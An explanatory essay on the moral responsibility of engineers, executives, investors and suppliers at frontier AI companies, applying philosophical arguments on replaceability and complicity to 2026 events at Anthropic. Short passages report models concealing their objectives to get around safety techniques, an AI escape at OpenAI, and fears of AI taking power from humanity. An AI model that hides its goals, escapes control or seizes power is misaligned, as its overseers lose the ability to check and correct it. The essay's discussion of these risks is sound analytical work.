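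AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that people who want the greatest total happiness might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs, and that a small group with such beliefs should not gamble with everyone's future. Its evidence about AI companies consists largely of personal connections and one researcher's estimates, so it is hard to say how common the view is. Concern for total happiness can also be a reason for caution, because extinction would prevent all the happy human lives that might otherwise follow.

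| What comes first | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive, if AI would cure ageing | Build | Build | Build, usually after a delay |
| Humanity's survival, if safe AI would remove a 10% danger | Build | Build, unless waiting would make it much safer | Do not build |
| A right not to face the risk without consent or a fair share of the benefits | Build, if the benefits are fairly shared | Build only with consent | Build only with consent, if at all |

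Builders who think the risk is one in a million can defend themselves on almost any of these views. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. At that level, his best defence on grounds of welfare depends on AI curing ageing or on the world being very dangerous without AI. He would still have to explain why he did not need anyone's permission, unless a rival was going to take the same risk anyway.

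## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work. His research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, had helped make systems such as ChatGPT possible. Fortune (2023) reported from the same interview that he could not see how to keep bad actors from misusing them. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

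Hinton was claiming that he was replaceable, and that the world would have been much the same without him. This is not an excuse in Gardner's sense, because it gives no reason for what he did, such as fear or confusion. Companies similarly claim that their rivals would do the work if they didn't, but an individual's choice is easier to examine, because someone who doesn't take a job usually leaves a vacancy that another person can fill.

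### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain on his wife is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the research will continue whatever George decides. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

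Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's welfare, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would develop a little more slowly. Williams was more interested in how utilitarians reach this answer than in whether it is right. They treat George's research and his rival's research as two possible sources of the same harm, and ask only which would produce less. This leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", in a way that he is not responsible for what others do.

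Williams connected this idea with integrity, which he understood as acting on the convictions around which a person has built their life. If George takes the job because of what his rival would do with it, he lets another man's ambitions determine how he spends his days. If he refuses and the rival invents a worse weapon, that is the rival's act, and George has only failed to prevent it.

An AI researcher who believes that nobody should build superintelligence is in George's position when a frontier AI company offers her a job in capability research. But many people who take such jobs think the technology would be wonderful if it were safe. Their convictions do not clearly require them to refuse, so Williams's argument has less force for them.

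### One bean from every plate

Two years later, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the argument from the opposite side, as someone who thought that results are what matter. He imagined a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons and admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but defends his work by saying that someone else will do it if he doesn't. If this is a good defence, it also covers a hired killer and a man who runs a gas chamber, because there is always someone else to do those jobs too. Hardly anyone would accept the defence from them, but Glover thought it was surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

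He began with people who say that their actions make very little difference. Sometimes they are under what he called a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains this with famine aid. A donor's money will not end a famine, but it may save someone's life, which makes a large difference to that person.

In other cases each person's effect really is tiny. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts. Every plate holds 100 beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anyone, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, people should count a contribution too small to notice as a fraction of the harm rather than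 as zero, so each bandit is still responsible for one lunch.

This does not answer the weapons scientist who says that his refusal would make no difference. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover did not think it helped to give the common reply, "What if everyone did that?" A full description of the scientist's act would include the fact that somebody equally qualified is waiting to do the job. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be the same as if they all refused.

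In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes mistakes people make when they calculate what they have done as members of a group. One mistake is to credit each member with an equal share of what the group achieved. Suppose 100 miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people have already volunteered, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. If you join as a fifth rescuer, your equal share is 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the four volunteers would have saved the miners without you, so by joining them you save no one and the ten other people die.

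Now suppose only three other people have volunteered, nobody else is available, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. If you don't join, the 100 miners will die. An equal split would still favor saving the 50, because it credits you with only 25 lives for joining. In both cases, you should ignore your share and compare what would happen if you joined with what would happen if you did not.

So far this supports Hinton, who was making that comparison. But Parfit thought it was also a mistake to look only at the effects of one person's act. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that cleared them, nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by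 itself.

This answer applies more clearly to a researcher's colleagues than to the person who would have replaced her. She and her colleagues all work on the same dangerous system, just as both gunmen fired at the same man, so she cannot clear herself by pointing out that the others would have finished it without her. A rival who was only waiting to be hired has done nothing, so it is less clear what Parfit's principle implies about that case.

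Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million people. Tiny chances add up when people take them repeatedly, as with successive AI releases.

### 160,000 deaths or 800?

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the method of counting. Suppose the 5,000 employees of an AI company jointly create a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 800 million expected deaths. An equal split gives each employee:

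8,000,000,000 × 10% ÷ 5,000 = 160,000 expected deaths

Now suppose that one of them is a capability researcher. If she left, the company would replace her, and after allowing for that, her presence raises the risk by one in ten million. The difference she makes is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths

The larger figure shows how much danger a fairly small group is creating, but not how many lives the researcher would save by leaving. If she used it for that purpose, she would be making the mistake of the fifth rescuer. The figure also changes for irrelevant reasons. If the company hired another 5,000 people to cook and clean, everyone's share would fall to 80,000, although nobody would be any safer. And because the cooks and the chief scientist get equal shares, the figure is a poor guide to how much each is to blame.

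The smaller figure is the right kind of number for her own decision. If she could expect to save 1,000 lives in another job, she has a reason to take that job. The figure of 800 is small only compared with 160,000, and most people would be horrified to learn that their choice of employer was as bad, on average, as killing 800 people. It is an unusual average, though, because there is no outcome in which 800 people die. Her presence will almost certainly change nothing, but there is a one in ten million chance that it will determine whether everyone lives or dies.

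We cannot conclude from the smaller figure that the staff as a group do little harm. If the figure were 800 deaths for every employee, the total would be 4 million, only 0.5% of the 800 million expected deaths. No employee's figure would include the other 796 million, because each calculation assumes that the other employees stay and that the company makes up for the one who leaves. If all 5,000 left and nobody replaced them, the whole risk would disappear.

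Nobody can measure a change in risk as small as one in ten million. The true change might be ten times as large. It might be negative if she is more careful than the person who would replace her, in which case her presence would save lives.

### Would someone else really do it?

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill measures a worker's effect by subtracting what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation MacAskill helped to found, used to give a simple form of this advice, sometimes as a partial defence of taking jobs that might do harm. It later apologised for not correcting itself sooner. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t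 as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that subtraction shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. A replaceable worker may therefore still do a great deal of harm.

Skilled people are often harder to replace than they think. According to 80,000 Hours, an employer that can't find a suitable substitute may leave the job empty, and the best candidate is often much better than the next. George probably is easy to replace, since he has no experience and few offers. But a company that pays an AI researcher many times the usual salary evidently thinks she is hard to replace. She can't consistently agree with the company about that and also excuse her work by saying that someone else would do it.

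Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that one person's decision about a job starts a chain of replacements. If George takes the job, his keener rival may join a different weapons laboratory and displace someone there. If George refuses, the rival takes the job and leaves a gap elsewhere, which a third chemist may fill. The chain may end with a laboratory one chemist short, or with someone staying in chemistry who would otherwise have left. A careful researcher who takes a job at an AI company therefore cannot assume that she has kept a reckless researcher out of the field.

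Even if someone else would do the same work, they might do it later. Hinton's excuse is quite plausible if he meant only that somebody would have got there eventually. Fermi's silence about fission in 1939 did not stop Joliot-Curie's group from publishing. But people admire Hinton partly because he kept working on neural networks when most of his field had given up on them. If his persistence made a difference, the same progress might have come some years later without him, so he can't easily take all the credit for it and still rely fully on the excuse.

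Small changes in timing can matter a lot. In the invented example, suppose safety research is reducing the 10% risk by one percentage point a year. An hour's delay then lowers the risk by slightly more than one in a million, preventing about 9,000 expected deaths. A researcher who brought the dangerous system forward by an hour would add about that many, over eleven times the 800 calculated above. However, about 7,000 people die every hour, and if Bostrom is right about ageing, reaching superintelligence an hour sooner could save many of them. It is therefore uncertain whether speeding up the work does more harm than good, but the reply that somebody else would have done it doesn't account for the effect of timing.

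The best argument for taking such jobs is that the replacement might do more harm. MacAskill gives the example of an engineer at a petrochemical company, whose carbon emissions harm everyone slightly. If she causes the company to emit less than her replacement would have, everyone is slightly better off, including the people she seems to be harming. A risk of human extinction is also spread over everyone, so a careful AI researcher could make the same argument if she really reduces that risk. MacAskill defends only "morally controversial" careers, not "reprehensible" ones such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. People who think AI companies are gambling with everyone's life will disagree with the companies' staff about which kind of career this is.

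Someone who takes a capability research job in place of a reckless person may still do harm, because if they are better at the job, they will make the systems more powerful sooner. George could avoid this by working slowly. Glover considered a scientist who does just enough weapons research to keep his job, and doubted that anyone could keep up such a deception for years without becoming dishonest in the rest of his life. He also noted that a scientist with scruples would probably have spent the time on something useful otherwise, while the other candidates might not have. The reasoning is simpler for safety research, because a more talented person should reduce the risk more.

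Refusing a job can also influence other people. Glover thought that a scientist who turned down weapons research on principle would make it a little less respectable among his colleagues, and could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He wrote that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Sometimes each refusal makes the next one easier, which he called a spiral, though it is hard to predict when one will start. Williams doubted that George's refusal would influence others, because hardly anyone would hear of it and other chemists had probably made up their minds. Glover accepted that someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have an influence that most scientists could not. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos could not influence anyone at the time, because it was unexplained.

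In experiments reported in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), people could make a selfish choice, knowing that someone else might make it if they declined. The results suggest that a clear social norm can limit the use of the "replacement excuse", that someone else would do it anyway. A 2017 working paper from the same project, also titled *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, states the result more definitely. People did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if another person would otherwise have been.

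A laboratory experiment is very different from a career in AI, but the result makes sense. AI researchers have no settled norm against making models more capable, and many admire people who do it well, so the excuse that someone else would do the work probably comes easily to them. A well-known researcher who publicly refused might therefore do more good by helping to create a norm than by withholding their own work.

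### Taking part when nothing would change

Suppose a company would have built the same system on the same day without a particular researcher. Many philosophers would say that she can still deserve blame for her part in it. As 80,000 Hours points out, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do so anyway. On this view, people are answerable for what they choose to take part in, and another person's willingness to do the same thing counts against that person but does not excuse anyone else.

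The usual objection is that this puts too much value on having clean hands. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover compares people who are too possessive about their own virtue to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. She is in a lake of fire, and an angel is pulling her out by an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks and she falls back in.

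Another of Williams's examples shows why this objection is serious. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself, and the prisoners beg him to accept. If Jim refuses in order to keep his integrity, nineteen people he could have saved will die. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot. Glover says that one can admire a man who cannot bring himself to do it and still think he made the wrong choice.

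Parfit gives a similar verdict on a stranger case. One man has tricked another into drinking a poison that will kill him within minutes. A third man can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks that the third man should do it and that the poisoner is the real murderer.

In both cases, however, someone gains when the agent takes part. Nineteen prisoners go free, and the third man saves a life. A researcher who says only that she is replaceable has not named anyone who gains from her work, apart from herself and her family. Family can be a serious reason, as it is for George, whose children are suffering. But if she is right that nothing would change without her, nobody outside her family is worse off when she refuses, so she can't be accused of letting others suffer to keep her hands clean. She would have a better defence if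 she could show that her work will make the system safer, but she would then be claiming to make a difference and could no longer use Hinton's excuse.

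## How is blame shared among engineers, executives and investors?

A frontier AI company employs thousands of people and depends on directors, shareholders and suppliers. Suppose it wrongly exposes everyone to a risk of death. An engineer can say that she only carried out the company's plans. The chief executive can say that other people built the system, and an investor can say that he wrote none of the code. All of this may be true, but if it clears each of them, nobody is to blame for a wrong that people committed.

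The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected two common answers. One is to blame whoever is in charge, even for things that subordinates did on their own. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which ignores the difference between the official who designed a bad policy and the one who typed it up. Thompson preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they did it willingly.

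His questions are sensible, but the first is difficult to apply to large groups. If a company would have built the same system without a particular researcher, it is hard to name anything she caused.

### Kutz and the bombers of Dresden

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Holly Lawford-Smith, *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*). In his chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he discusses the Allied airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945 and started a firestorm. One crew's bombs hardly affected the size of the fire, yet Kutz holds each airman accountable for all of it, because each intentionally took part in the raid.

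On this view, a capability researcher is accountable for the danger her company creates because she knowingly joined the project of building its models. This is true even if she doesn't want anyone to be in danger, just as an airman who helped bomb Dresden might have hoped that its people would escape.

Lawford-Smith thinks Kutz's principle spreads accountability too widely. She imagines a man, Manu, who learns that his workmates want to play rugby in a park. To clear a space for them, he shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Manu has helped bring about the game, but his workmates should not have to answer for the spitting. Kutz's principle seems to imply that they should, because Manu was acting for their shared purpose. Under the principle, an AI company's engineers would likewise be accountable if a colleague secretly faked a safety test to speed up a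 launch.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests another reason for blaming people who make no difference, which is that a professional can be complicit because his role depends on the principles of the organisation he works for. This would help to distinguish a company's researchers from its cooks. A cook does the same job in any canteen, but the job of making the next model more powerful exists only because the company has decided to build one.

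Kutz describes intentional participation as a threshold. Someone who has crossed it has something to answer for, but this does not settle how much.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to settle how much blame each person bears for a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, which they distinguish from committing the wrong together. The lookout and the driver in a gang of bank robbers are not accomplices in this sense, because they share the plan and carry out parts of it. Lepora and Goodin call such people co-principals, and in their summary of the book (2017) they hold each of them fully responsible for the result. A friend who drinks with the robbers but does nothing to help them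 is not complicit in the robbery.

For everyone in between, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, gives this formula:

blame for complicity = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- B is how bad the main wrong is.
- R is how responsible the contributor is for her own act. She must have acted voluntarily, and she must have known that she was contributing and that the thing she contributed to was wrong. It is enough that she could and should have known.
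- C is the size of her contribution. It depends on how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could have reversed it, and whether she helped to make the plan or only followed it.
- S is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery, but he has no real choice, so R is zero and so is his blame. The formula measures how bad the wrong is, which can differ from how guilty the main wrongdoer is. *On Complicity and Compromise* describes a man who kills a woman because somebody has threatened to kill his wife. The killing is worse than the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame.

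In an example with invented numbers, two employees of a firm that sells a dangerous drug act freely and know what it does, so R is 1 for both, and B is also 1. A chemist who improves the drug and is keen to sell it has C = 0.5 and S = 0.2, which gives a blame of 0.7. A bookkeeper who dislikes the business has C = 0.1 and S = 0, which gives a blame of 0.1. If the firm had deceived the bookkeeper so well that he could not have found out the truth, his R and his blame would fall to zero.

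The second half of the formula is flawed because it leaves out B. Sharing a shoplifter's purpose therefore adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless S already accounts for the difference. This flaw matters little for AI companies, since hardly anyone there wants people to die, but their staff can share the purpose of building superintelligence despite the danger.

Complicity also requires a wrong that people contribute to. If the benefits of AI justify the risk, nobody at the company is complicit. If they do not, the wrong is imposing the risk, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

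### What did they know?

Anthropic's staff have publicly acknowledged the danger, so it is easy to show that they knew of it. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the company, accusing AI developers of gambling with people's lives, and two senior colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with much of the criticism. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people intend. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what might come once AI systems help to build more capable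 successors.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carry on because of commercial pressure and because they are afraid of less responsible rivals. If he is right about seniority, the people who contribute most to the danger are also the least able to claim they didn't know about it.

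However, Lepora and Goodin hold someone responsible only if she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to a wrong. Someone who knows that AI could kill everyone may still believe that a careful company makes this less likely, and so not think she is contributing to a wrong. To hold her responsible, one has to show that she should have known better. This is much harder than showing that she has read Hubinger's posts, because thoughtful people disagree about whether such companies reduce the danger.

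People should also not be considered more culpable because they are frank about the risks. The researcher who resigned had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well whereas OpenAI's had not "deeply internalized" them. OpenAI's staff do not deserve less blame, since they could easily have learned about the risks. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5%. Anyone who joined a frontier AI company after that had reason to look into the danger.

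Anthropic has warned investors too. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus, a legal document describing the business and its risks. The company wrote there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were aligned might decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026)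 reports that an earlier draft described the returns on safety spending as unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models.

Companies list such risks partly so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned, so the wording is weak evidence of what any executive privately believes. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought it played the danger down. But the wording is good evidence about the people who bought the shares, because they could and should have read it.

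### Eight people and one company

The ratings below assume that a frontier AI company is wrongly exposing everyone to a serious risk of extinction. They describe typical cases, and particular people may deserve much more or less blame.

| Person | Willing and informed? | Contribution to the danger | Shares the purpose? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Very large | Yes | Highest |
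| Board member | Yes | Large, if the board has real power | Usually | High |
| Capability researcher | Yes | Medium to large | Often | Medium to high |
| Early investor | Mostly | Large while money is scarce | Often | Medium to high |
| Chip supplier | Yes | Large but indirect | Mainly wants sales | Medium |
| Product engineer | Partly | Small | Varies | Low to medium |
| Safety researcher | Yes | Small, and may reduce the danger | Usually not | Low or none |
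| Buyer of listed shares | Could have been | Tiny | Mainly wants a return | Very low |

The chief executive is a co-principal because she adopts the plan, directs the people who carry it out and can order them to stop. She would be less to blame if a government had forced the company to continue, or if she had tried to stop the work and the board had overruled her.

A board member usually has less influence over daily work but can dismiss the chief executive. How much that power matters depends on who really controls the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to represent the public's interest. An outside director there might oppose a dangerous project and lose. She would deserve little blame if she voted against it and said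 why, but her weakness would not excuse voting for it.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* distinguishes contributing to a wrong from being a co-principal in it. Someone who improves a facial recognition method contributes to whatever harm others later do with it, while consultants who install such a system to help an oppressive regime track innocent people are co-principals. A capability researcher at a frontier AI company is closer to the consultants, because her own employer trains the dangerous model and she knows which one it is. Her blame rises if she chose the direction of the research and falls if she only ran other people's experiments. It also falls a little if losing the job would mean losing her right to live in the country, although a researcher with offers from several employers can hardly say she had no choice.

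Product engineers build the app through which people use the model, or help customers install it. Their work brings in money for the next model, but it is far from the dangerous step. An engineer who designs the tools that let a model act on its own for days contributes much more to the danger than one who improves the billing page. New staff may have heard only a cheerful account of the company's plans, and their responsibility grows as they learn more.

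The safety researcher usually knows as much as anyone, but if her work only makes the models less dangerous, she is not contributing to the wrong at all. She would be more to blame if her methods mainly made the models easier to sell, or if she kept quiet while managers used her results to justify a launch she thought unsafe.

A new company may be unable to train anything without an early investor's money, but the same sum matters much less once banks and funds are competing to invest. An investor's knowledge also depends on when they invest. Someone who invested while a company promised to stop if it could not control its models had a better reason to trust it than someone who invested after it withdrew the promise. The earlier investor still has to decide whether to keep their shares once the promise is withdrawn.

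A frontier AI company buys so much computing power that its chip suppliers know very well what it is building. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. This weakens any comparison between chip suppliers and a steelworks whose customers include arms makers, although both sell a general-purpose product. Suppliers' blame also depends on what else they do. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, planned to invest in Anthropic along with Microsoft, which would make it a part-owner as well as a supplier. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, that urged the American government not to restrict models that anyone can download. Such models are cheaper and more flexible, but harder to control after release. Suppliers deserve more blame if they campaign against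 sensible limits than if they only fill orders, and less if they help governments enforce limits.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, so someone who put in $1,000 supplied about one part in 81 million. Someone who later buys shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly. Lawford-Smith argues that shoppers who know about sweatshops and buy the clothes anyway can be complicit by deliberately overlooking the wrong. A share buyer who reads about the risk of extinction and thinks only of the price does something similar, but his blame is still very low because so little depends on him. A fund that buys billions of dollars' worth of shares and always votes with the management bears more blame.

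### Broken promises and profit

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while racing to build self-improving AI. They included safety researchers, several prominent moral philosophers, and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Kutz signed too. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center charged that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

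The second charge concerns the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing dangerous models. Until February 2026, it committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptably low, even if its rivals kept going. Breaking a promise can be wrong in itself, because people may have relied on it. Some employees probably joined Anthropic instead of a rival because of this promise.

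*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a reply to another critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar charges in October. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and admitted that Anthropic had made some other mistakes. He said its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards for everyone. He also listed choices that had cost the company money: supporting a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. It had also lost government business by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

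The signers' complaint that Anthropic had weakened its pledges "quietly" seems unfair in the case of this one. Even a hostile critic, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, called the change "a strategic announcement". And keeping the promise could increase the danger if pausing alone would only let a more reckless company take the lead. But Anthropic's rivals were already racing when it made the promise, so it needs to explain what it has learned since. A commitment to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, so it is weak if the company reserves the right to change its mind at that point.

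Lepora and Goodin's formula does not include profit. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can build it more safely than competitors, and whether being paid billions for it matters. He says he has no confident answer and is sure only that people who take on this task have an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

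An executive who has made a fortune from a dangerous technology has less excuse for continuing, because she can afford to stop. The work would be wrong even without the money, just as designing an unsafe dam would be wrong even without a fee. She also has a strong motive to believe that her company makes the world safer, and she should recognize this and ask people with nothing to gain to check her reasoning. If she doesn't, she is culpable for her mistakes in a way that a disinterested person might not be.

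Amodei's list is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic cares only about money. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on it were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. But none of the choices required the company to give up its place at the frontier. Since Amodei believes that Anthropic does the most good by staying there, nearly every advance that makes money also counts as part of its safety strategy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from his list what he would do if staying at the frontier conflicted with safety.

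### Can an investor buy safety?

Some people say they funded AI companies to make them safer. ArcaMax recounts that Elon Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, expecting it to remain a non-profit that would develop safe AI for the public's benefit, and later sued it. As a donor he expected no share of the profits, so his motive was better than an ordinary investor's. But his money helped found a company he came to regard as dangerous, and his influence over it did not last.

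An investor who offers this defence needs to show that he obtained real power, such as a board seat or a veto over dangerous projects, and that he used it to reduce the danger by more than his money increased it. Suppose a fund's investment lets a company build a larger model, which raises the risk of catastrophe by two in a million, while the fund's director secures better tests, which lower the risk by one in a million. The fund has still raised the risk by one in a million, even if it sincerely wanted to help. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the fund's investment adds almost no risk, and the defence becomes much stronger.

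Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares can hardly use this defence, because the founders control the important votes. An early investor has a stronger case, because a young company that badly needs money may accept conditions. An early investor who asked for none bought a stake in the profits and should not describe it as influence over safety.

### Too lenient or too harsh?

Even when thousands of people make small contributions, grading does not leave everyone with little blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. When five people rob a bank, each is guilty of the whole robbery. Similarly, a chief executive's blame does not shrink when the company hires more engineers. For people lower down, Kutz's threshold sets a minimum, because they knowingly joined the project and must be able to justify that, however little they added.

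The formula can also be far too harsh. It multiplies each contribution by the badness of the wrong, and endangering eight billion people is extremely bad. Suppose a getaway driver in a bank robbery scores R = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.5, with no extra blame for shared purpose. He gets 0.5. A product engineer scores R = 0.5 and C = 0.00001, and B is a million:

0.5 × 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 5

The engineer would be ten times as blameworthy as the driver, which is hard to believe of someone who improved a chatbot's menus. If B is only a thousand, her score falls to 0.005, and she is almost innocent. The formula doesn't set the scale of B, so people can choose a value that gives the verdict they want. The formula is more useful for comparing people who contributed to the same wrong, because B is then the same for all of them. It can show that a chief executive is more to blame than a product engineer,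 but not whether the engineer is more to blame than a robber.

Another worry is that any talk of complicity condemns people who are trying to reduce the danger. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers, who face a similar problem when they have to give supplies to a warlord to reach the people he is starving. In their view, the workers contribute to a wrong, but doing so may still be right if it is the only way to save lives. They think it is more honest to call this a lesser evil than to deny doing anything wrong because one's intentions are pure.

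A safety researcher who invents a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so she may reduce one danger while helping to fund the next. If the good outweighs the harm, she deserves credit overall, though she should keep checking that it does. The company may also use her presence to persuade investors and new employees that it is safe, even if she never agreed to that. She can limit this effect by saying publicly what her team cannot yet do, as Hubinger and Marks did two months before the share sale.

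## Should people who fear catastrophe leave AI companies?

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 set off an autumn-long argument about whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should keep working for the companies that might cause one. His colleagues Hubinger and Marks answered him by criticising AI development in public, and they kept their jobs at Anthropic.

### Three people who left

Coxon was a capability researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. He wrote in his resignation posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that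 Coxon gave up his equity, a stake in the company, to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't prove him right.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he had planned to explain himself later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to speak sooner. He shares Coxon's fears, and thinks AI systems could permanently take power from humanity if companies build them as planned in the next few years. He blames competition more than any one company, and thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an accident as bad as OpenAI's July escape.

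Benton believes companies could at least hold AI progress at today's pace. He says they lack the political will to do so, and also the legal cover, because rivals that agree to hold back may be breaking competition law. He doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies, so he joined METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks, to help show that outsiders can check them. Unlike Coxon, who stopped doing work that he thought increased the danger, Benton left work that was already meant to reduce it for a place where he expected to achieve more.

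Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time but did not explain why until November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) praises the company's sincerity but is no longer confident that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. He describes a trap for well-meaning people. If Anthropic is justified in pushing ahead because its rivals are less trustworthy, its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of those rivals, since otherwise they would have to think worse of their own work. He did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

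### Bengio's letter

In October Yoshua Bengio addressed *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He starts by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue with research he loved. He calls this motivated reasoning and says that ChatGPT made it impossible to sustain.

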